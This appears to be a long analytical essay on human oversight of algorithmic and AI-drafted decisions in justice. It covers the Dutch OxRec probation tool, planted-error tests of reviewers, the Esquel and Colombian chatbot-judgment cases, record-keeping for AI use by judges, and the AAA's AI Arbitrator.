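### The official reply and the pause

In Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government passed on the probation service's view that its professionals decide and that the algorithms act as a "mirror" for the officer's judgement. In this account the tool checks the officer, whereas the legal safeguard is supposed to have the officer check the tool. If officers adjust to the tool whenever they disagree with it, that safeguard is not operating.

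The ministry also argued that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed any advice, let alone any sentence, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether algorithmic estimates had demonstrably led to an unjustly heavier punishment for anyone. The state secretary answered no in March and referred to the same explanation (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, 2026). That answer offers little reassurance, since the government also says that it cannot identify such cases. In an internal briefing, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid had already acknowledged that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to detain a suspect before trial.

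The ministry is probably right about individual cases, but the service could estimate how well its officers did on average. If it kept the answers they entered, it could recalculate each score without the software faults and identify the cases where the faults had changed the category. If officers departed from 20% of the unaffected categories and 60% of the affected ones, usually towards the corrected category, they would have been catching many errors without knowing the cause. If they departed from about 20% of both, their disagreements had little to do with the faults. The inspectorate did not investigate how far officers and judges had adopted wrong estimates, so this would be new evidence from real cases about human oversight.

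The service kept using OxRec for months after it learned of the problem. According to an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the inspectorate told the service and the ministry of its provisional findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn but did not pause the tool until February, after what the ministry called careful preparation. At the usual rate, officers would have used it more than 20,000 times between mid-2025 and the pause. Jessica Westerik, a director of the largest probation organisation, called the findings "confronting and valuable" in ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*.

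During the pause, officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but measures such as a second reading by a colleague replace the score. A colleague who reads only the first officer's draft will miss whatever it leaves out. The second reading comes much closer to an independent check if the colleague reads the file and notes a risk category before opening the draft.

The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, including a full verification of the software. It is also examining whether using the neighbourhood score and income leads to unlawful discrimination. In March 2026, the government still expected to report to parliament on progress in the autumn.

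### Running a planted-error test

A court doesn't have to wait for an inspector to discover a fault. It can give reviewers cases that contain known errors and count how many they correct. It should never do this in a live case, because a missed error could put someone in prison. A safer procedure uses closed cases in a separate copy of the system:

1. Choose closed cases that the reviewers have not worked on, and remove the names.
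2. Put one error in some of the machine outputs and leave the others sound. Two experienced judges should agree beforehand on what is wrong in each altered case and what a correct result would be. They should also agree that the remaining outputs are sound.
3. Keep the errors fairly rare, for example 30 in 150 cases. Reviewers who find an error in every second file will start to expect them.
4. Tell reviewers that the exercise includes errors, but not how many or where. Give them the same time, files and software as on an ordinary day.
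5. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it. A reviewer who marks a passage as odd and then approves it has missed the error. Count any sound output that the reviewer makes worse as a false override.
6. Show reviewers their results afterwards, and keep individual scores away from decisions on promotion. Otherwise people will learn to pass the test by objecting to everything.

Suppose the reviewers correct 18 of the 30 planted errors. The catch rate is 60%, but with so few errors, a standard exact calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 41 to 77%, so a court can't use the result to claim that its reviewers catch most errors. The court would need around 90 planted errors to narrow the interval to about ten points either side of 60%.

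Even the calculated interval assumes that the results are independent. If five judges each reviewed six of the errors, they might catch 6, 6, 4, 1 and 1. The total is still 18, but the chance of catching the next error depends heavily on which judge receives the case, so the interval is too narrow as a guide to other judges.

The sound cases matter as much as the altered ones. Suppose the reviewers make 12 of the 120 sound outputs worse, a false-override rate of 10%. By the review formula given earlier, reviewers with a 60% catch rate then do more good than harm only if more than one in seven of the machine's real outputs is wrong. If the machine is right 90% of the time, these reviewers would make nine good outputs worse and correct six bad ones in every hundred.

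The total can also hide large differences between kinds of error. These invented results add up to the same 18:

| Planted error | How a reviewer could find it | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| A draft cites a real precedent that does not support the point | Read the precedent | 9 of 10 |
| A draft leaves out an important mitigating fact | Read the case file | 8 of 10 |
| A score comes from the wrong formula | Recalculate the score | 1 of 10 |

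If a court gets these results, its reviewers seem quite good at checking drafts but almost useless at catching a fault like OxRec's. More training would probably not help them much in finding errors in the formula. The court would do better to have a technician test the software and to stop counting the judge as a safeguard against that kind of error.

A planted-error test has other limits. It includes only errors that somebody thought of, so a test designed by the probation service would probably have left out a swapped formula if nobody there had imagined one. Reviewers who know they are being tested are also likely to be more alert than they are during ordinary work with a full docket, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. The test also works poorly for the many sentences that have no agreed right answer. If the usual range is 20 to 36 months, no panel can call a proposal of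 30 months an error, but the proposal may still lead a judge who would have chosen 22 months to impose a longer sentence.

### Whether judges have time to check

Reviewers who catch errors in a test may be unable to do so at their normal pace of work. Shenzhen's courts, which use an AI system to help draft judgments, reported an average of 744 cases per judge in 2025, an increase of 249.

We can convert these to hours by assuming that a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, or 2,000 hours, all on cases.

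| | 495 cases | 744 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 hours spent on cases | 4 h 2 min | 2 h 41 min |
| A quarter of the hours spent on other duties | 3 h 2 min | 2 h 1 min |
| All 2,000 hours spent on cases, after a one-hour hearing | 3 h 2 min | 1 h 41 min |

If total working hours stay the same, the time per case falls by a third. If each case also needs a one-hour hearing, the time left for reading, deciding and checking falls by 44%. At two minutes a page, a judge with 1 hour and 41 minutes could read about 50 pages but would then have no time to compare the draft with them.

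This doesn't prove that Shenzhen's judges check drafts badly. The first row shows 81 fewer minutes per case, but the software may save more than that by organising documents or writing routine passages. Judges may also work longer hours or have more help from assistants, and the additional cases may be simple debt claims that need only a few minutes. An average across a whole court is weak evidence about criminal sentencing. The figures also don't show that the drafting system caused the increase, since a rise in filings could have forced judges to take more cases anyway.

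The figures do give an assessor a reason to measure review time directly. One way is to have several judges review a sample of drafts with no time limit, record how long a proper check takes, and compare this with the time judges spend on similar drafts in ordinary work. If a proper check takes 50 minutes and judges usually spend 12, the court knows that its judges don't have time for the oversight they nominally provide. The court should also run the planted-error test at the ordinary pace, because a catch rate measured without time pressure would overstate how many errors judges catch in ordinary work.

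### Forming a view before seeing the output

OxRec's software asked officers for their final judgement just after showing them the score, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid saw a risk that this order would anchor their judgement to the score. The service did instruct officers to compare their own assessment with the tool's. But an officer who hasn't written the assessment down can easily revise it on seeing the score, without quite noticing.

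To enforce the precaution already suggested against anchoring, the software could require the officer to enter a category before it shows the result. For an AI-drafted decision, the judge's note would cover the outcome and the main reasons. The judge has to base the note on the file and the hearing, because a summary by the same system may leave out the same things as the draft.

Having reviewers write a provisional view before they see the machine's output should reduce anchoring, but they may then defend that view against good advice, which would raise the false-override rate. A court can test both effects in the planted-error exercise by randomly assigning reviewers to write a provisional view either before or after they see the output, then comparing the two groups' catch rates and false-override rates.

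A single court may be too small for this exercise. It needs about 150 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance (the usual convention) of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, and more if the same few judges review many of them. Several courts could share a set of test cases. The records would be useful even before there were enough for firm conclusions, because each would show what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer and whether they then changed their mind.

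## Showing that a judge controlled an AI-drafted judgment

In Esquel, a town in the Argentine province of Chubut, an appeal court annulled a robbery conviction after finding a chatbot's words in the judgment. The province's highest court reversed the annulment in March 2026. Both courts had read the same text, but they disagreed about what a judge who uses a language model must be able to show. A dated note of the judge's own view would have been useful in this case.

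### The line left in the Esquel judgment

In November 2023, somebody broke a window of a flat in Esquel and took 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. On 4 June 2025, Judge Carlos Richeri, sitting alone, convicted a man of the robbery and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison. The case depended heavily on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer who had watched it said he recognised the defendant and his grey Renault Clio. An expert said the images were too poor for a full technical comparison, but the man in them looked very much like the defendant. Three defence witnesses said the defendant had been working elsewhere.

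The defence argued that the footage and the expert's report were both invalid. It had seen no official record of how the police copied the footage, and the report was dated later than the day set for the examination. Richeri rejected both arguments in part IV of his written judgment. Just above that part was a line he had evidently not written: "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

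The appeal judges noticed the line while checking how Richeri had answered the defence, although neither side had mentioned it (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025). On 15 October 2025, the three judges unanimously annulled the judgment and the trial on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before a different judge. They barred the new judge from imposing a longer sentence and the prosecution from showing the footage, which it had failed to play at the first trial. They also referred Richeri's conduct to the province's Superior Court, which supervises judges.

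The line proves that a program, almost certainly a chatbot, produced some version of part IV, and that Richeri signed the judgment without removing the program's introduction. It doesn't show which program he used, what he asked it, or whether he had already decided the point. He may have written all the arguments himself and asked the program to tidy them. Neither court's judgment records any explanation from him.

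### The case for annulment

Chubut's judges may use generative AI under rules that the Superior Court adopted in 2025. A trained person must review every output before it enters a case, users must protect personal data, and nobody may delegate a judicial decision to a machine. The passages that Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel quotes do not expressly require a judgment to mention the tool. Judge Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, inferred that requirement from the principles of transparency and supervision.

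The chamber started from the defendant's right to a decision by a judge whom the law had appointed beforehand, which Argentine lawyers call the guarantee of the natural judge. He also had a right to have a second court review the reasons for his conviction. The chamber couldn't tell whether Richeri or the program had produced the reasons on a point that decided whether the main evidence counted. It couldn't fix this by answering the defence's arguments itself, because it would be deciding them for the first time and the defendant would lose that review. The chamber therefore treated part IV as if it contained no valid reasons.

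Judge Martín Zacchino examined the line almost word by word. He reasoned that "re-edited" might describe harmless tidying, but that removing the citations prevented readers from checking the sources, and that nobody could tell how much of the text Richeri had pasted in. Judge Hernán Dal Verme asked whether the program had been given information about the defendant's earlier property offences, which might have biased its answer on the evidence. He also checked the record of the spoken verdict for adequate reasons but found only the conclusion.

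The judges also found two oddities in part IV. It described the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", although nobody had played it at the trial. It ended by stating that Richeri had treated the evidence as valid for the assessment in the pages that followed, which led Estefanía to suspect that he had weighed the evidence before ruling on its validity. The mistake about the footage is arguably better evidence of poor review than the leftover line. A judge who missed that line may still have checked the reasoning, but one who had sat through the trial and read part IV carefully should have noticed a false statement about central evidence. A judge writing without a chatbot could make the same mistake, though.

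### The case for reading only the published reasons

Two prosecutors challenged the annulment, and the Superior Court (Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut) reversed it on 13 March 2026 in *Provincia del Chubut c/ PAYALEF, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. Under Chubut's code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a decision only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The Superior Court found neither. The chamber could not reconstruct how Richeri wrote the ruling, but in the Superior Court's view this did not prove that a machine had replaced his judgement.

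More broadly, the court argued that appeal judges review whether the reasons in a judgment are rational, sufficient and consistent, but not how the judge arrived at them, because deliberation is secret. A judge may read a textbook, talk to academics or use software without accounting for it, and the court thought that a duty to list these materials would threaten judicial independence. The AI rules still bind judges as part of their official duties, but a breach doesn't by itself invalidate a judgment.

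The Superior Court sent the case back to the Esquel chamber for different judges to decide the defence's original arguments. Its ruling on AI binds those judges. On 29 September 2026, Infobae's *Lo que la inteligencia artificial no puede automatizar* (2026) reported that the file had returned to the chamber but gave no result, and no later decision seems to have been reported. The outcome of the disciplinary referral is also unclear. *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (Guajardo, 2026) reported that Richeri was still passing sentences in September 2026, but this doesn't show whether the Superior Court took any action against him.

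The Superior Court was right that the leftover line couldn't prove delegation, and a new trial is a drastic remedy for a doubt about who drafted four or five paragraphs. But the court's demand for concrete harm puts the defendant in much the same position as Loomis in Wisconsin. The prompts and drafts would be the best evidence that the program decided the point, but he can't see them because deliberations are secret. The court also insisted that human control must be "real, critical and prior" to the judgment, but did not explain how anyone could check this. Diario Río Negro's *Listo para copiar y pegar* lists as an open question what should happen if a tool really did influence the reasoning.

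In its reasoning, the court also didn't address the false statement about the footage, which anyone could find by comparing the published reasons with the trial record. The new panel may still have to address it. At the appeal hearing, the defence had complained that the prosecution never showed the video.

### Colombia: a judge who disclosed his questions

In Colombia, a mother asked the courts to exempt her autistic son from payments towards his therapy, and an appeal judge ruled in the boy's favour. Unlike Richeri, he included in his judgment his questions to ChatGPT about the rights of autistic children in the health system, together with its answers. The Constitutional Court selected the case for review because of this, and ruled on it in August 2024 (T-323 of 2024).

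*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) compares the ruling with the Esquel annulment. When the Constitutional Court asked the judge to explain himself, he said he had consulted ChatGPT only after reaching his decision. The court accepted this, concluded that he had not delegated the decision, and let it stand. It also held that a decision made without a human judge's own assessment would be invalid, and warned that a chatbot may invent rulings and laws.

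The Colombian judge's disclosure that he had used ChatGPT is a more useful way to distinguish the two cases than who benefited. It meant the court had something specific to ask him about. A child received therapy in Colombia and a man received a prison sentence in the other case, but that can't be the whole justification for the different outcomes, because the health insurer that lost in Colombia was also entitled to a judge's own decision. The disclosure did not prove the judge's account of the order of events, since a judge can be honest about using ChatGPT and still be mistaken about how firmly he had made up his mind beforehand.

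### What each test can miss

The three courts applied different tests. The Esquel chamber looked for traceability, meaning a record that shows others what the machine contributed and what the judge did with it. The Colombian court asked whether the judge had decided before consulting the tool. The Superior Court of Chubut looked only at the published reasons.

Three invented judges show how badly the tests can fit the problem:

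| What the judge did | Traceability | Decided first | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided from the file, had a chatbot tidy the text, and left the chatbot's introduction in | Fails | Passes, if the court believes the judge | Passes |
| Let a chatbot decide, deleted every trace, and signed a fluent, accurate text | Passes, because nobody suspects anything | Passes, if anyone asks and the judge lies | Passes |
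| Decided from the file, disclosed the chatbot's help, and overlooked an invented precedent | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Only the second judge gave up the decision, yet no other judge can pass all three tests. Giammalva Bonfigli makes this criticism of how the Esquel chamber applied traceability, arguing that the chamber caught a careless judge but would have missed a tidier one who had delegated just as much. Estefanía admitted that the chamber would never have discovered the chatbot without the leftover line.

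The test of whether a judge decided before using the AI depends on the judge's own word, and judges soon learn which answer passes. Even a truthful answer may not show whether the judge controlled the judgment. A judge who has already decided may ask the chatbot for supporting arguments and adopt bad ones. A judge who reads the AI's draft first, doubts it, goes back to the file and reaches a careful decision of their own has exercised real control but would fail the test.

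Reading the published reasons works best for errors that are visible in the text. An appeal court in the Argentine city of Azul annulled a family court's decision in 2026 because it rested on false citations, according to Perfil's *Cuando la IA dicta sentencia*. In the United States, federal judge Julien Xavier Neals had to replace a ruling in a securities case that cited nonexistent precedents. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel lists his case as an example of the misuse of AI. Its brief account establishes that the precedents were false and the ruling was replaced, but not who used an AI tool or whether Neals had checked the draft.

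This test is much weaker when the outcome lies within a judge's discretion, because a competent paragraph of reasons can justify any sentence in the usual range. An appeal court that reads only those reasons will find nothing wrong with them, even if the judge took the figure from a chatbot.

Courts can't fill the gap with software that claims to detect machine-written text. In a later Argentine case, reported in Diario Judicial's *Señor Fiscal, no use ChatGPT*, the defence asked a national appeal court in Buenos Aires to strike out a prosecutor's brief as the work of an unsupervised chatbot. The court refused, citing the Chubut ruling, and described such detectors as fragile, prone to error and insufficient as proof. One judge pointed out that the defence's own brief numbered two sections "2" and then skipped to 4, an error that would look suspicious by the defence's standard. The court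 also refused a forensic examination and an internal audit, which it considered delaying tactics. In the court's view, human control over the content makes a document valid, but the defence had no practical way to show that this control was missing. Unless a document contains a leftover chatbot phrase or a false citation, other people depend on its author to disclose the use of AI.

### The comparison with clerks

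Judges have long signed other people's drafts. Law clerks at the U.S. Supreme Court write draft opinions, and court staff in much of Latin America do similar work. Hardly anyone argues that this deprives the parties of their lawful judge. If a judge may sign a clerk's draft, it isn't obvious why a machine's draft should be constitutionally different.

Chubut's code of criminal procedure prohibits judges from delegating judicial functions to subordinates and invalidates the result if they do. Zacchino considered whether a subordinate had written part IV, which he thought would be more serious than using a chatbot, but Richeri had no such staff. Comparing a chatbot to a clerk therefore helps a judge only if the comparison is about drafting, since letting a clerk decide is no easier to defend than letting a chatbot decide.

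Giammalva Bonfigli considers several replies to the objection, including one based on accountability. The court appoints and supervises the clerk, binds them to confidentiality and can discipline them, but it has no such authority over the supplier of a public chatbot. This difference matters for protecting the defendant's data, but it doesn't make the clerk's reasoning the judge's own. A judge can also borrow an argument from a textbook whose author has no duties to the court, provided the judge has tested it.

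Another reply is that the clerk knows the file. Giammalva Bonfigli assumes a chatbot that has never seen it. That assumption fits less well with court systems that process whole case files, such as Shanghai's. Clerks can misread a file too, but one who has worked through it can tell the judge that a witness seemed unsure or that the footage was never played. A program given only the judge's summary can't report such details if the summary omits them.

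The most important difference between using a clerk and using a chatbot is in how the judge can supervise the drafting. A judge can ask a clerk why an argument disappeared between two drafts, and the clerk can usually remember. A chatbot asked the same question generates a new answer, which may be plausible without describing how the earlier text was produced. But judges often supervise clerks poorly too. An overloaded judge can sign dozens of drafts without reading them, and an appeal court will seldom find out.

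Some philosophers object that the real difference is that a clerk reasons and a machine doesn't. Rodríguez Puerto, whom Giammalva Bonfigli cites, argues that algorithms can't evaluate human problems or choose between rival interpretations of the law without programmers' help. Giammalva Bonfigli answers that the guarantee requires the judge who signs to take responsibility for the reasoning and be able to defend it, and has never required the drafter to understand the draft. On this view, a machine's lack of understanding matters because it makes errors more likely and harder to spot, so the judge has more to check.

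This answer seems right. But if the concern is whether anyone can verify the judge's review, a court that demands records for machine drafts should be able to explain why it demands none for clerks' drafts. The best explanation is probably that clerks are already appointed, supervised and questioned, however imperfectly, and no such system covers a judge's private use of a chatbot.

### What a useful record contains

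The Esquel judges said they would have needed to know which program Richeri used, what instructions and case data he gave it, and what precautions he took against its errors. Giammalva Bonfigli adds a check of every legal citation, a declaration that the judge adopts the text, and notice to the parties. These items, together with the draft, the judge's changes and the judge's own earlier view, make a fairly complete record.

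| Entry | What it could have settled in Esquel |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Whether Richeri used a public chatbot or a court system, and where the case data went |
| Prompts and documents supplied | Whether he asked for a tidier text or for a ruling, and whether the program knew of the earlier convictions |
| The machine's draft | How much of part IV the program wrote |
| The judge's changes | Whether he corrected anything of substance |
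| Sources checked | What the missing citations were, and whether he compared the text with the record of the trial |
| The judge's own view, with the time | Whether he had decided before he asked |
| Notice to the parties | Whether the defence could have raised any of this on appeal |

The court should save the text the program produced, because suppliers change their models and the same prompt may produce a different answer a month later. It should also save any version the judge wrote first. The word "re-edited" suggests that an earlier version of part IV existed, and without that version nobody can tell whether the program rearranged Richeri's arguments or replaced them.

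Suppose Richeri had kept such a record. At 9:10 he notes that he will reject both challenges because the defence hasn't shown how the missing police records harmed it. At 9:40 he gives the program his own two-page draft, with names removed, and asks for a shorter version. The new version states that the prosecution played the footage at trial. He checks the recording of the hearing, deletes the statement, and reconsiders how much weight to give the officer's description without the footage.

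An appeal court could learn a lot from that last step because it shows the judge correcting the draft with outside information. If he had skipped it, the same record would show a judge who decided first and kept every document but missed an important error. The timed note and the saved prompts are mainly evidence of who decided, while the changes and the sources checked are better evidence of how well he reviewed the draft.

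The judge could briefly state in the judgment which AI tool was used, which parts it helped to write and what it did, such as shortening the judge's own text. The defence would then know where to look for invented authorities or missing arguments, and the parties wouldn't need every draft. The Buenos Aires city courts already require judges and staff to document their use of AI, verify the results and take responsibility for the final text, according to Giammalva Bonfigli.

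Records are easier to keep for tools with a limited set of outputs. The Buenos Aires city prosecution service has developed one such tool, Prometea, since 2017. It runs on the state's own servers, classifies repetitive cases and suggests one of a fixed set of outcomes. An official can change the suggestion. Giammalva Bonfigli cites figures of 1,000 files completed in 45 days instead of 174, with 96% accuracy after human review. Those figures don't show how many wrong suggestions officials corrected, but Prometea's records could, because an official either accepted or changed each suggestion. A chatbot's draft contains dozens of smaller choices of fact, law and emphasis, and a judge can accept most of these without noticing.

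### The costs of keeping it

The most serious objection to these records is that they expose deliberation. Judges need to be able to try out a bad idea and abandon it. If the parties could read a judge's provisional note, the loser would treat any change of mind as proof that the machine had decided the case, even though a good draft can properly persuade a judge. Superiors might also read the notes, and a judge who expects that may write with them in mind.

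A court could reduce the problem by giving the parties the short notice in the judgment and keeping the prompts, drafts and provisional note under seal. An appeal court could open the sealed material for a specific reason, such as a false citation or a chatbot's phrase on a decisive point. In Chubut, even this would probably conflict with the Superior Court's view that judges don't have to account for the materials behind a decision. Elsewhere it may be a reasonable compromise, and it would let an appeal court resolve a doubt like the one in Esquel without ordering a new trial.

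Records also take time. A judge with 744 cases a year, the Shenzhen average, who spent ten minutes on the record for each would spend 124 hours, or more than fifteen working days. Software can save prompts and drafts automatically, so the judge would need to write only the provisional view and the list of sources. A court could also require the full record only where the tool helped with a disputed issue, and accept a brief notice where the tool corrected spelling.

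If judgments were annulled automatically whenever a judge admitted to using a chatbot, judges would stop admitting it, and courts have no reliable way to detect undisclosed use. It would be more sensible to treat disclosed use as routine and reserve discipline for concealment and for false statements in the record. Where the law allows, an appeal court that finds undisclosed use on a decisive point could first ask the judge to explain it, as the Colombian court did.

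None of this stops a judge from producing a record without doing the review. Declaring "I have reviewed and adopt this text" takes one click. A judge can consult a chatbot on a private phone, write the "provisional" view afterwards and then open the official tool. The judge can also have a language model write the note explaining how the draft was checked. A court system that withholds the draft until the judge has saved a view prevents some of this, but the judge can still consult a chatbot on a private phone first.

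An assessor should compare a sample of records with the case files and final judgments. The number of changes is a poor measure of the judge's control, since a judge can replace fifty words without changing the reasoning, or rightly leave a sound draft alone. Corrections of fact or law that required reading the case file are much stronger evidence. If such corrections are rare, the drafts may simply be good, and tests with planted errors can help to determine whether they are. But if the records contain identical declarations and no substantive corrections, and the judge signed a twenty-page draft within four minutes, there is evidence that the judge used the tool but hardly any that the judge reviewed the draft.

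## Examining the human review of AI-drafted arbitral awards

The appeal judges in Esquel found a line written by a chatbot because they were reviewing the judge's reasons. The losing party in an arbitration seldom gets such a review, so the arbitrator who signs an AI-drafted award is usually the last person able to correct it.

The best-documented system of this kind is the AI Arbitrator, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR). Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI arbitrator for use by a major arbitral institution. It opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, and now also takes commercial disputes of the same form.

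Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case". The AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, presents the software as mainly a tool for analysis and summaries. The two descriptions are compatible, but the rules better describe what the human arbitrator receives, which is a complete answer with reasons.

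### Agreeing to the process

The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, the AAA refunds the claimant. It also moves the case to its ordinary procedure if the contract provides for AAA arbitration.

Under the original version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable for submissions began when the respondent filed a response or the deadline for one passed. Someone could have read this as allowing a case to go ahead against a respondent who had stayed silent. Since February 2026, the timetable has started only after the respondent consents. The version in force on the filing date governs the case, so anyone reviewing an early award should check which version applied.

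*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that parties can also agree to use the platform before any dispute exists. The rules don't make clear what happens if a company signs such a clause and later refuses to use the platform. Read literally, they seem to send the case to ordinary arbitration, but only the AAA has authority to interpret them.

### What the software learned from

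The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consultancy McKinsey. According to Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026), the developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards from AAA cases and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Construction lawyers and arbitrators commented on its output in repeated rounds of testing.

This is sensible preparation for routine building disputes. But an award contains the facts the arbitrator thought important and often leaves out the rest of the file. In its public descriptions, the AAA mentions training on awards but not on the submissions behind them. If the developers used only the awards, the software learned how arbitrators justify their conclusions but had no way to compare those conclusions with the evidence.

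The lawyer Omer Er warns in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report) that training on past awards may entrench old biases and suppress new arguments. Gorer (2026) adds in *AI Arbitration* that the training set may be selective because awards are often confidential. Outsiders can't easily test either concern.

Suppose the drafting software was trained on past awards in which contractors usually lost claims for extra work done without a written order. It would probably draft an award against the next contractor who made such a claim. That draft would be wrong if the contract allowed oral orders. An arbitrator who also expects such claims to fail might miss the error unless they read the clause on extra work.

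### What the human arbitrator sees

The software produces text at five points before the final award.

| Stage | The software's output | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of a party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The party, who confirms or corrects them |
| Case summary | Both sides' positions and the main issues, with a timeline | Both parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
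| Key issues | Summaries of the points to decide | The arbitrator, who can edit them |
| Analysis | Reasoning on each key issue | The arbitrator; the parties never see it |
| Draft award | A proposed result with brief reasons | The arbitrator; the parties never see it |

*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, calls the parties "the first level of human oversight". Their review is one of the better features of the design because they know the dispute, have money at stake, and see the software's account of the case before anyone relies on it. Few criminal defendants have had a comparable chance to correct a risk score.

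The safeguard depends on both parties taking part. If a respondent agrees to the process but files nothing, the case still goes ahead. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note on changes made that January, describes how the platform organises the material it has and marks the gaps for the arbitrator. The arbitrator knows that evidence is missing, but nobody has checked the software's summary from the absent party's side.

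The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes a process in which the arbitrator steps in before the software writes its legal analysis. The arbitrator reads the software's summaries and the parties' comments, then confirms the structure that the analysis will follow. The arbitrator can therefore correct a badly framed issue before it affects the rest of the analysis. By then, though, the arbitrator has already read the software's version of the dispute, and the published procedure has no step at which arbitrators record their own provisional view.

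The rules do not expressly require the arbitrator to read the original submissions. They limit the arbitrator to the arguments and evidence in those submissions and require diligence and good faith. Diligence arguably includes opening the exhibits. The American Arbitration Association makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the draft's deficiencies, and trains arbitrators to review AI-generated analysis. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* points out that this safeguard works only if arbitrators examine the underlying material instead of being led by the AI's output.

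In a hypothetical case, a subcontractor claims $48,000 for delay. The contract allows the claim only if the subcontractor gave written notice within seven days, and an email in exhibit 14 gave that notice. The software summarises exhibit 14 as "correspondence about the schedule". The subcontractor, who has no lawyer, sees nothing wrong with that description and approves it. The draft award then rejects the claim for lack of notice.

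An arbitrator who reads only the summaries and the draft will find that they agree. The draft's citations to the record won't help much either, because they lead to the documents the software used and not to the one it misinterpreted. Only someone who opens exhibit 14 or asks the parties directly about notice will discover the mistake.

### Time, pay and disagreement

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The key issues, the analysis and the draft all seem to come after those comments, so the arbitrator has to fit most of the review into a week. That may be enough time for a sixty-page file, but it is much tighter if the file runs to six hundred pages or the arbitrator has another hearing that week. The AAA may extend the award deadline only in unusual and exceptional circumstances.

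The $2,500 covers both the AAA's administrative fees and the arbitrator's pay. The rules don't specify how the fee is split or whether an arbitrator earns more for rewriting a draft. As a rough illustration, if the arbitrator received half the fee and valued their time at $400 an hour, that share would pay for just over three hours. A respondent with a counterclaim pays another $2,500.

Brauer (2026), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, notes that a single arbitrator typically handles small documents-only construction cases for a fixed fee. Even before AI drafting, that fee already gave the arbitrator a reason to be quick, but they still had to produce an award, which is difficult without some knowledge of the file. Approving a finished AI draft may take minutes, while replacing it may take a day. If the pay is the same either way, an arbitrator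 who disagrees with the draft does the extra work for no extra pay.

Formally, the arbitrator has complete authority over the draft and can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The rules don't require them to give the AAA a reason for a change. This is more freedom than a judge in Jiangsu has when a departure from the predicted sentence triggers a warning.

Oddly, the software selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The rules don't give its selection criteria. There is no evidence that it favours arbitrators who finish quickly, but if it did, those who read slowly would see fewer cases. A party can object to the choice on grounds such as bias, and the AAA will then remove the arbitrator.

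Some disagreements can't be resolved by editing. Suppose the arbitrator concludes that the case depends on which of two managers is telling the truth about a phone call. There is no hearing, and the timetable includes no round of questions from the arbitrator. The AAA can take unsuitable cases off the platform, and probably should do so here. It would be useful to know how often arbitrators ask for removal.

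Once the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. If the subcontractor realised what had happened to exhibit 14 and wrote to the arbitrator the same afternoon, the arbitrator could not change the result, even if they agreed that the award was wrong.

### What the AAA has published since the launch

According to Quinn Emanuel, the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. In mid-May, the firm still described the system as limited to construction cases. The extension to commercial cases is therefore recent, and any record of real awards must be short.

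The AAA advertises cost savings of 35 to 45% and resolution 20 to 25% faster. In October 2025, before the launch, it gave almost the same figures and attributed them to "early testing". Its product page now refers to "early results" but does not give the number of cases or describe the comparison. Law firms and legal publications have widely repeated the percentages, but they attribute them to the AAA, so they add no independent evidence.

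The projections are also hard to reconcile. Akin reports that the AAA expects a typical small case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40 to 50%, which is about twice the advertised one. The rules allow ten business days each for the respondent's agreement, the claimant's submission, the respondent's submission and the claimant's reply, and five for the award. A case that used all of this time would last 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the period for the parties' comments. The parties control 40 of those 45 days, so a 30-day case is possible only if they file early, and software that helps the arbitrator has little effect on when they file.

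The AAA does not seem to have published any figures that would help someone judge the review, such as how many cases have finished, how often respondents refuse, how many drafts the arbitrators changed, how long they spent on each, and how many awards parties have challenged in court. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know in each case whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, which calls the system a supervised workflow rather than a robot judge, includes later challenges among the measures that users might track.

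Without these figures, nobody outside the AAA can tell whether its arbitrators usually rewrite the drafts, tidy them or sign them as they are. Even the share of drafts changed wouldn't show whether the review catches errors, because it is only an override rate. The AAA is better placed than most courts to test this. It has a large stock of closed cases, and its product page names 17 arbitrators on the panel, so it could give them old files with planted errors and publish the share they caught.

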